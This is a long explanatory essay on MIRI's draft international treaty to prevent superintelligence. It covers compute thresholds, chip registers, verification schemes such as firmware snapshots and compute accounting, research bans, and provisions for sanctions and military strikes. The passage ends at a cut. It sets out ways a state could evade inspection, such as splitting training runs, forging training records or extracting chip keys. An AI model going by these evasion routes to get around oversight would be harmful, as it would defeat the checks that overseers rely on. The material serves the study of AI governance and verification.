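# Treaties to limit AI by tracking chips: MIRI's proposals and their forerunners

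## Who wants a treaty on AI training, and what it would do

Some AI safety advocates want governments to sign a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, with inspectors to check that states comply. No such treaty exists. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system do what people want, and that building one anyway would plausibly lead to human extinction. They add that even a 10% chance of this, a common estimate among researchers, would justify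 stopping, since nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

### Why chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them, and inference is the later computation in which the finished model answers a question or writes a program. "Compute" means both the hardware and the amount of arithmetic it performs, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, the AI chip used as the draft's unit of measure, performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so a single chip running at full speed would take about 96 years to train the model. Developers finish in weeks by linking thousands of chips.

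A treaty can control those thousands of chips because they are expensive and very few firms can make them. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Software is harder to control, since anyone can copy a program onto a memory stick without inspectors knowing. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Inspectors at a handful of sites could count new chips as they leave. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, however much arithmetic went into training it. They propose limiting the arithmetic instead because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training, while nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities.

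This reasoning holds only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so the draft also restricts some research. Once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to police inference too, which Scher and colleagues admit would take more invasive controls. Their draft lets people keep using existing models.

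### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. An open letter had just asked AI companies for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky (2023) thought far too little. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power used in any training run, with no exception for militaries. The cap would be lowered over the years as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The article came up at a White House press briefing. In Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, the reporter complained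 that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own policy might start.

Later that year Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put the ceiling into treaty language. Under their text, states would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, and regulate those above a lower threshold. The ban covered possessing and using such systems, so unlike MIRI's draft, it would have outlawed models already in service. States would report their own large stocks of chips and meet every year in Geneva to review the threshold. Any state could leave on six months' notice. Miotti and Wasil left the hard parts, including the inspection protocol and the agency that would run it, for later negotiation. A state that suspected a violation would report it to the UN Security Council, and the text did not provide for the use of force.

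MIRI took up treaties late in its history. According to MIRI (2025), it worked mainly on the technical problem of safe superhuman AI from 2000 to about 2022, then turned to warning the public that the AI race was heading for disaster. Lisa Thiergart founded its technical governance team in February 2024, according to MIRI, and that November she and Aaron Scher published a study of ways to verify an AI agreement. The team's subsequent research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favoured building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal machinery for restricting dangerous AI, and later using it for an international halt. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares demanded an international ban in their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty, which spells out what such a ban would involve, appeared two months later.

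### Two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, without enforcement elsewhere, the halt would last only until the next contender caught up, probably within a couple of years. So they want every state to join the treaty and the two leading powers to run it.

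An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and each would have a veto because the Council would decide by consensus. The Council would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspect sites, and appoint the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would receive the chip registers and review training plans. In an emergency, the director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

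Other countries would have little say. A French laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both physically present at the facility. The Council's members can amend the treaty by agreement among themselves, while other countries can only send recommendations, which the Council need not adopt. The authors defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and lets the rules change quickly. They leave room for more Council members, and they accept that the other permanent members of the UN Security Council will join only if the terms suit their national security and economic interests. They suggest offering reluctant states access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if inducements fail.

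The veto also leaves on-site checks weakest between the two leaders, the United States and China, which trust each other least. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site requires the consensus of the Council, so under the current text either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having each of them run its own verification effort, drawing on its intelligence agencies, and by requiring the technical body to give both countries everything it learns.

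Taiwan needs special handling, because it produces most of the world's AI chips and would probably not be a party to the treaty. It is also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues think a similar arrangement could work for chips.

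Nobody expects the two governments to sign all this from a standing start. The authors sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The two heads of state declare, among other things, that they will not be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips at home.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
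3. The two governments negotiate limits and test the methods for verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. States use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as mass unemployment and concentration of power.
6. The world applies the solutions and builds superintelligence.

The fifth stage could last decades. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had a record of success over years, experts agreed that its methods work, and strong controls against misuse were in place. In the forum discussion under *New Report*, one participant answered the complaint that the treaty lacks an exit plan by pointing out that it sets up a body with the authority to change the rules. But each Council member can block changes, so a halt meant to be temporary could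 continue after the reasons for it had gone, simply because Washington and Beijing disagreed about the evidence.

A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording borrowed from older arms treaties. Unlike those treaties, the draft requires the departing state to destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand control of them to the Council during those 12 months, and leaves it open afterwards to the same enforcement as any outsider. The authors admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work in practice. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

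### Sanctions, sabotage and airstrikes

Under Article XII of the draft, a party with credible evidence that a state or company is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions" against it, even if the target has not joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then turn to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The party does not need the Council's permission to act, but the Council reviews the action afterwards.

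The threshold for action is also lower than it looks, because under Article II the parties assume that any unauthorised training run over the limits is meant to produce superintelligence. A company that trained a chatbot somewhat over the limits could therefore expose its host country to action under Article XII, although the response would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

Critics had objected to the same idea in Yudkowsky's article two years earlier. One commenter on a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-member unless that state attacks first, and added that Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was unlawful and so could not serve as a precedent. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they extend to pre-emptive action. They also cite the Stuxnet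 cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states do such things, but not that a treaty can make them legal. The promise in Article XII not to treat a strike as aggression binds only members, and non-members are more likely to retaliate. In a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker offered the treaty's precedents as evidence that similar things have happened before, but warned the audience not to think of the plan as a "super normal thing".

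The more serious worry is escalation. Another commenter, on a second copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, was alarmed that Yudkowsky wanted governments to commit in advance to striking countries that include nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues answer that writing the threat down is safer than leaving it implicit, as most treaties do, because states are more likely to be deterred if they know beforehand what would provoke a strike. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) goes further and compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance of former rivals against a common threat, which it calls a closer analogy than nuclear nonproliferation.

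The threat of an airstrike seems plausible against small states, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when it was bombed. North Korea left the NPT, built a bomb and was put under sanctions, which the authors acknowledge did not stop it. If the offender were Russia or one of the two founding members, the threat would be much harder to believe and so would be less of a deterrent. The authors reply that leaders who understood the danger would probably be willing to act.

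A government might also use Article XII as a pretext for an attack. The draft rules out annexation, regime change and resource extraction, and it requires the attacker to publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council can then find the action unjustified and penalise the attacker. But if that finding needs consensus, like the Council's other decisions, the two members best able to carry out such a strike, the United States and China, could each veto a ruling against themselves.

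Another concern is domestic surveillance. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that gathers AI hardware into known sites and keeps track of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since the first controllable superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. They also note that the US government already runs extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Their argument is less persuasive to readers who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, who would see the treaty as a definite expansion of state power to prevent a speculative concentration of power. The treaty text includes the monitoring duties, but the protections against domestic abuse (narrow legal authority, transparency, multilateral control) are mostly suggestions in the accompanying discussion.

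### What it would cost, and who is willing to pay

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would take losses, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They consider all of this better than a race, and they try to limit the harm by exempting narrow uses such as medical tools and self-driving cars. Giving up the American lead is probably the hardest part to win agreement on, because the United States is one of the two governments that must sign for the plan to work.

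They also concede that the political will does not exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat this concession in the version they published under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. A month earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders told an audience that there was no treaty and "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate, as quoted in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

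In the autumn of 2026, Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot before prohibiting it. After world leaders at the UN called for reining in the AI race, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, but asked for practical solutions. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, as cited in josefely (2026), *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* MIRI keeps a memo of official Chinese statements since 2017, which it interprets as willingness to engage on global AI governance.

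None of this amounts to support for foreign inspectors in data centres. A person can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity bills, and a government can favour "global governance" without wanting to give anyone a veto over its laboratories. MIRI's *Summary* replies that many policies lack political will until they suddenly gain it, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss, and that a text should be ready when that happens. But a treaty drafted in advance becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues judged theirs technically sufficient if it took effect in 2025, when they wrote it, and warned that AI systems able to automate AI research and the spread of chips would both weaken it.

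## Setting the limit and finding the chips

The draft's limits will become outdated, as will the rest of the text. Scher and colleagues chose them in 2025, when a near-frontier model such as DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which they call the Strict Threshold. The Monitored Threshold is a hundred times lower, at 10^22 FLOP. A developer planning a run between the two would have to show the Coalition Technical Body all its training code and data and an estimate of the compute, then wait for the American and Chinese inspectors to approve. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

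The draft sets a separate limit for models that predate the treaty, capping their further training at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded, so the cap is meant to keep people from improving these models much.

The last limit applies to hardware. Any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job.

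An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit precision, where each number takes up half the space. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run keeps the chips busy half the time, so a chip running at 8-bit precision averages about 990 trillion useful operations a second. Sixteen chips, the hardware limit, therefore deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 a second. At that rate they reach the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the upper limit of 10^24 in two years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s reaches the upper limit in under three hours.

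So the owner of a small undeclared cluster could exceed the Monitored Threshold in a week, but would need a very long time to break the ban. The authors would have preferred a lower limit, and mention eight chips as a possibility. They settled on 16 because very few individuals own that many and because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find.

### Compute or perplexity

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the compute used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, as a "highly imperfect proxy" for risk. A little extra training could make a harmless model dangerous, or somebody could find a harmful use for the model without changing it.

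In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model reads a passage it has never seen and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

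The loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and they began solving open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for labs to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

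A perplexity limit is attractive because it takes better training methods into account. If a lab learns to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, it hits the limit with a third of the compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by a commenter from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who preferred perplexity to compute alone for much the same reason, saying that efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research.

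Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, around 0.904, yet Anthropic's internal capability index scores them at 127 and 142.5, as The Rupture Brief reported. If labs could not improve pre-training, they would put more into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks this may be the more dangerous path.

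In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared openly published reasoning models of equal perplexity and found that their scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (the 95% interval runs from 35% to 75%). A perplexity limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at best. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies neatly to the leading labs' closed models, especially if a limit left later training as the only way to improve them.

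Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across labs. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any common limit than they are. Measuring per character would remove that difference, but each lab also tests its models on its own private code.

For a treaty between rivals, compute has two advantages over perplexity. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, so its limits cover the stage that Kaplan worries about. Inspectors can also calculate the most compute a data centre could have used from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without access to the model. To check perplexity, they would need that access and a test text that the developer had not trained on. But a fixed compute limit has a serious weakness, because it doesn't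 account for better methods.

### Three times less compute every year

Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. After three years, a permitted training run of just under 10^24 FLOP would match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, about nine times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. To keep abilities at their original level, the technical body would have to cut the Strict Threshold to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP and the cluster limit from 16 chips to less than one. Inspectors would then have to police ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

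Newer estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, which compounds to between 8- and 216-fold over three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers the rate from benchmark scores, training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but the result ranges from no saving to fiftyfold depending on how the data are fitted. If the rate is sixfold, the draft's limits would become ineffective much sooner than its drafters assumed.

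The savings also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which current language models use. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer contributed a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of average progress at once. An authority that lowered its limits by two thirds every January would keep up with average progress but not with another jump of that size.

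The same paper found that new methods cut the compute needed for big training runs by a much larger factor than for small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, the savings were perhaps twentyfold over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. If that pattern holds, someone training on a few hidden chips would gain less from new methods than a large lab would, which would help inspectors. But 10^16 FLOP is a millionth of the Monitored Threshold, so the result may be weak evidence about the runs that would concern inspectors.

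### Banning research

For these reasons the draft bans some research too. Article VIII covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run over many small sites, advances in chip fabrication, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. It includes chip efficiency because a data centre that draws less power is easier to hide. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which nobody may fund, teach, publish or carry out. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

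Scher and colleagues would verify the ban mainly by tracking people. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Each country would have an agency that stayed in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list, so inspectors could also catch a violation when somebody tried to use a banned discovery. An unfamiliar algorithm in the submitted code would be evidence of illegal research.

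The paper admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and its own commentary gives many of the arguments against doing so. Its closest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, including private citizens. It is still unsettled whether this is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could rule. On penalties, a footnote suggests that states consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The paper also draws on gentler models, such as the centre that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs from 1994.

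The ban probably could not be verified even if states accepted it. Millions of people know the basics of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative to today's methods might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Interviews would also miss research done by AI. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that AI might take over the search for better algorithms relatively early. If it does, inspectors would learn less from interviewing 5,000 researchers than from checking what the declared chips are running.

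### The search

None of these limits can be enforced until inspectors know where the chips are. The danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, even if they are a small share of the total, so counting new chips as they leave the factory would not be enough. The search therefore begins with the chips already in use.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would first have to declare them. Each government would then give the technical body a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, updated every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, with monitoring added. Owners of smaller clusters, below about 1,000 chips, would move them into a shared secure facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. Broken chips would stay on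 the register until officials had certified their destruction, so that nobody could have a chip removed as broken and then repair it.

Sales records provide a check on the declarations. Chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, know who bought their products over the past few years. Domestic authorities would see the full records, while foreign inspectors might see only samples. Even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier, though smuggled chips can drop out of the records.

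Satellites can spot the biggest sites by their size, their electrical substations and their waste heat. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so hundreds of thousands of them use as much power as a small city. A government might disguise such a site as an aluminium smelter, which needs similar transmission lines, so one proposal is to send inspectors to every smelter.

Inspectors would also follow up suspicions raised by other methods. Once the Council had approved a short-notice inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers could report a hidden site anonymously. The draft offers them and their families asylum and voids any non-disclosure agreement that would keep them quiet.

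Appendix D of the draft rates these methods by the size of the cluster. The ratings here are for foreign inspectors checking on another state:

| | 100,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | under 3 hours | 12 days | 2 years |
| Deadline for registering the cluster | day 1 | day 10 | year 2 |
| Compulsory declarations | very useful | very useful | very useful |
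| Sales and supply-chain records | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | somewhat useful | no use |
| Power monitoring | very useful | no use | no use |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful |

Methods that work without the host's cooperation mostly stop working at 16 chips. Satellites can't detect so few, and inspectors need to know which building to visit. Declarations and sales records still get the top rating, but a government that wanted to cheat could falsify its declarations and might tamper with the sales records. Whistleblowers are the main independent check left. Police searching their own country have more options, such as posing as buyers of illegal chips. All the ratings are the authors' judgement and do not come from a trial.

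The deadlines seem sensible for a cluster working alone, because below 10,000 chips each deadline is about as long as the cluster would take to reach the Strict Threshold. But 63 hidden clusters of 16 chips have the capacity of a 1,000-chip cluster. If their owner could make them train together efficiently, they would reach the threshold in about 12 days, while inspectors might not find them for two years. The appendix's timetable also conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster. A government that followed the timetable would breach the treaty for about 20 months.

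New chips are easier to follow. Monitoring would start where companies make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, and continue through packaging, testing and sale until the chips reach a declared facility. Two or three companies make most of that memory, and probably only two or three plants run the TSMC process used for most AI chips. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also limit yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

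### Tracking chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips, whereas much writing on AI governance assumes they would look for data centres. The main reason is that a state could split a forbidden run between sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 H100s each have the same capacity as one with 100,000. Even if the split added 30% to the cost, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A navy could even power a site with its ships' reactors.

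Most data centres also have nothing to do with AI. Inspecting them all would waste effort and mean asking governments to open the buildings that house their classified networks. Chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor large data centres, but they would not rely on finding secret ones. MIRI repeated the recommendation in a summary of the study in March 2026.

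Inspectors could keep track of a chip in two ways. They could visit declared data centres, check a random sample of chips against the register and leave cameras behind. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings. Alternatively, servers around the world could send the chip signals and time its replies. A reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The owner would reveal only the chip's rough location and would not have to admit anyone.

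Remote reporting relies on a secret key inside the chip, which proves that the right chip is answering. A state that extracted the key could install it in another device, which would answer from the declared site while the real chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubted that current chips could withstand a well-funded government, and expected better-protected ones to take at least two years. They thought it might be quicker to fit existing chips with a small secure processor in a tamper-proof case, which would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms. Governments would still have to find the existing chips before engineers could fit the device to them.

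## Checking what the chips are used for

Finding the chips tells inspectors little about what their owners do with them. A data centre can train a model and answer customers' questions on the same hardware, and from outside the two look much alike. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares the problem to uranium, since a plant can make reactor fuel and bomb material with the same type of centrifuge. Nuclear inspectors can at least take a sample of the uranium. Shavit's design gives AI inspectors something to sample too, namely the numbers in a chip's memory. (Chinchilla was a language model from 2022 that took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train.)

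### Snapshots and records

During training, each chip holds part of the model, a block of millions or billions of parameters that change with every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally freezes the chip for a moment and copies this block to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that serves as a fingerprint because nobody can find a different block with the same hash. The hash stays in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the inspectors trust. The firmware takes these snapshots at random times, so the owner can't prepare for them.

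The owner keeps a record of every training run: the code and settings, the data in the order they were used, and full copies of the model saved during training. These determine the parameters almost completely, so retraining from a true record should reproduce the snapshot. Shavit hopes that a false record that also reproduces it would be very hard to construct.

An inspector picks chips at random from a register and either visits the data centre or has the owner send the servers to a neutral site. The inspector checks each chip's serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the owner has to produce the record of the run it came from. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector chooses a few short stretches to repeat. A computer starts from one saved copy of the model, repeats the recorded steps and compares the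 result with the next saved copy. The test allows a small difference, because hardware noise makes even identical runs produce slightly different results.

An owner could avoid these checks by using uncounted chips, so Shavit also proposes that governments track chips from the factory and keep a directory of who owns them.

The inspector sees only hashes of the model, the data and the code. The originals go into a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides oversee, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster confirms that the material matches the hashes, reruns the chosen stretches and reports a pass or a fail. It could run other agreed checks in the same way, such as whether the data included code for cyberattacks. A treaty could then set narrower rules than a cap on compute.

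Shavit leaves several problems open, and forgery is the hardest. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of checking training records, and here the forger may be a government that knows the true record and would spend more on faking another than the training run cost. As one defence, the owner can log a hash of the data and settings before training begins. Shavit sees no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

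AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish these from training. Until somebody finds one, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the owner agrees to submit. The two sides would also have to trust the firmware, although the company that writes it might be working with one of the governments.

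### How many chips to inspect

If a share *q* of an owner's chips took part in a banned run, the chance that *n* random inspections all miss them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If 10% of the chips took part, 44 inspections have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If 1% did, the same chance requires 459 inspections. These numbers are the same for an owner with ten thousand chips and one with ten million. But a run of a given size uses a fixed number of chips, which is a smaller share of a larger stock, so catching it takes more inspections as the stock grows.

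Shavit's formula also allows for chips that took part but happened not to log a snapshot. To catch a run with probability *p*, inspectors have to sample at least *s* chips in every monitoring period of *T*ₘ days, where

*s* = [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)] × *T*ₘ/*T*  and  *q* = [*H*/(*aTC*)] × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)).

*H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* the number of operations a chip performs in a day, *T* the length of the run in days and *C* the number of chips the owner has. So *H*/(*aT*) is the number of chips the run needs, and dividing by *C* gives the share of the owner's chips that this represents. The last factor is the chance that a chip has logged at least one snapshot, if it logs *f* a day on average. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, this chance is 95%.

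Shavit calculates that inspectors need about 24,300 samples a year for a 90% chance of catching an owner of 100,000 H100s who does a training run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP). They need 771 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP and 60 for one of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because each chip goes through more rounds of sampling. Using more chips for a shorter time raises it. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors can correct for this by searching for runs half as large.

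Several companies might also pool their chips, so an international agency would have to treat all the world's chips as a single stock. Shavit assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the agency would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

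MIRI's draft treaty bans runs a tenth that size, setting its Strict Threshold at 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, enforcing that limit would take about 2.3 million samples a year and 2,300 inspectors. At the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, one or two of these chips could finish a run that size in a month, so inspectors would have to check nearly every chip every month. Random sampling works well against very large runs, but enforcing the draft's lower limit requires something closer to constant monitoring. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips.

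### Accounting for every chip-hour

In MIRI's 2024 study, Shavit's re-running method is one part of a wider scheme called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre registers what its chips did, proves as much of this as it can, and shows that the unproven chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

The larger a data centre is, the greater the share of its chip time it has to account for to rule out a hidden run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 hours on one H100, at the speed the draft treaty assumes. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it would have to account for about 61% of them to show that it had not done such a run. One with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours and would have to account for 99.6%. Scher and Thiergart also point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a declared run of 10^25 FLOP might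 really take 1.5 × 10^25, and inspectors would need to know that the extra computation came from this repetition.

Re-running a declared job can confirm almost anything about it, but the owner has to put the job's code and model into the trusted data centre. Scher and Thiergart compare their sensitivity, when international tensions are high, to that of the location of nuclear weapons, so they look for methods that don't require the owner to hand them over.

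The method they examine most closely is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. Engineers would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. A pod that runs a finished model sends out only tokens, a few bytes each. Pods that train a model together must exchange updates to its parameters at every step, about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. A connection can easily be fast enough for the tokens but far too slow for the updates. Inspectors could check the cabling and install cameras without seeing the code. The limits might also block some legitimate uses, such as models that work with images or video.

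This method also fits MIRI's later treaty less well than it fits the 2024 study, which was concerned with large runs. A single pod of 128 H100s could pass the Monitored Threshold in 22 hours and the Strict Threshold in about three months, without exchanging any data with other pods. Pods would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need a second method inside them.

One possible way to check what chips are used for is to measure their power consumption. This is a poor guide on its own, because a government could disguise training as ordinary use if it accepted an efficiency loss of perhaps 20%. But an inspector could read the code once, record how much power the chips draw while running an approved model, and then watch only for departures from that pattern.

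The most ambitious option is the small secure processor in a tamper-proof case that MIRI also proposed for locating chips. It could count a chip's operations, log its memory or limit which other chips the chip can communicate with. It could also require a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. If the case really were tamper-proof, inspectors might not need to know where the chip was. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not built in a secret weakness.

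Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop:

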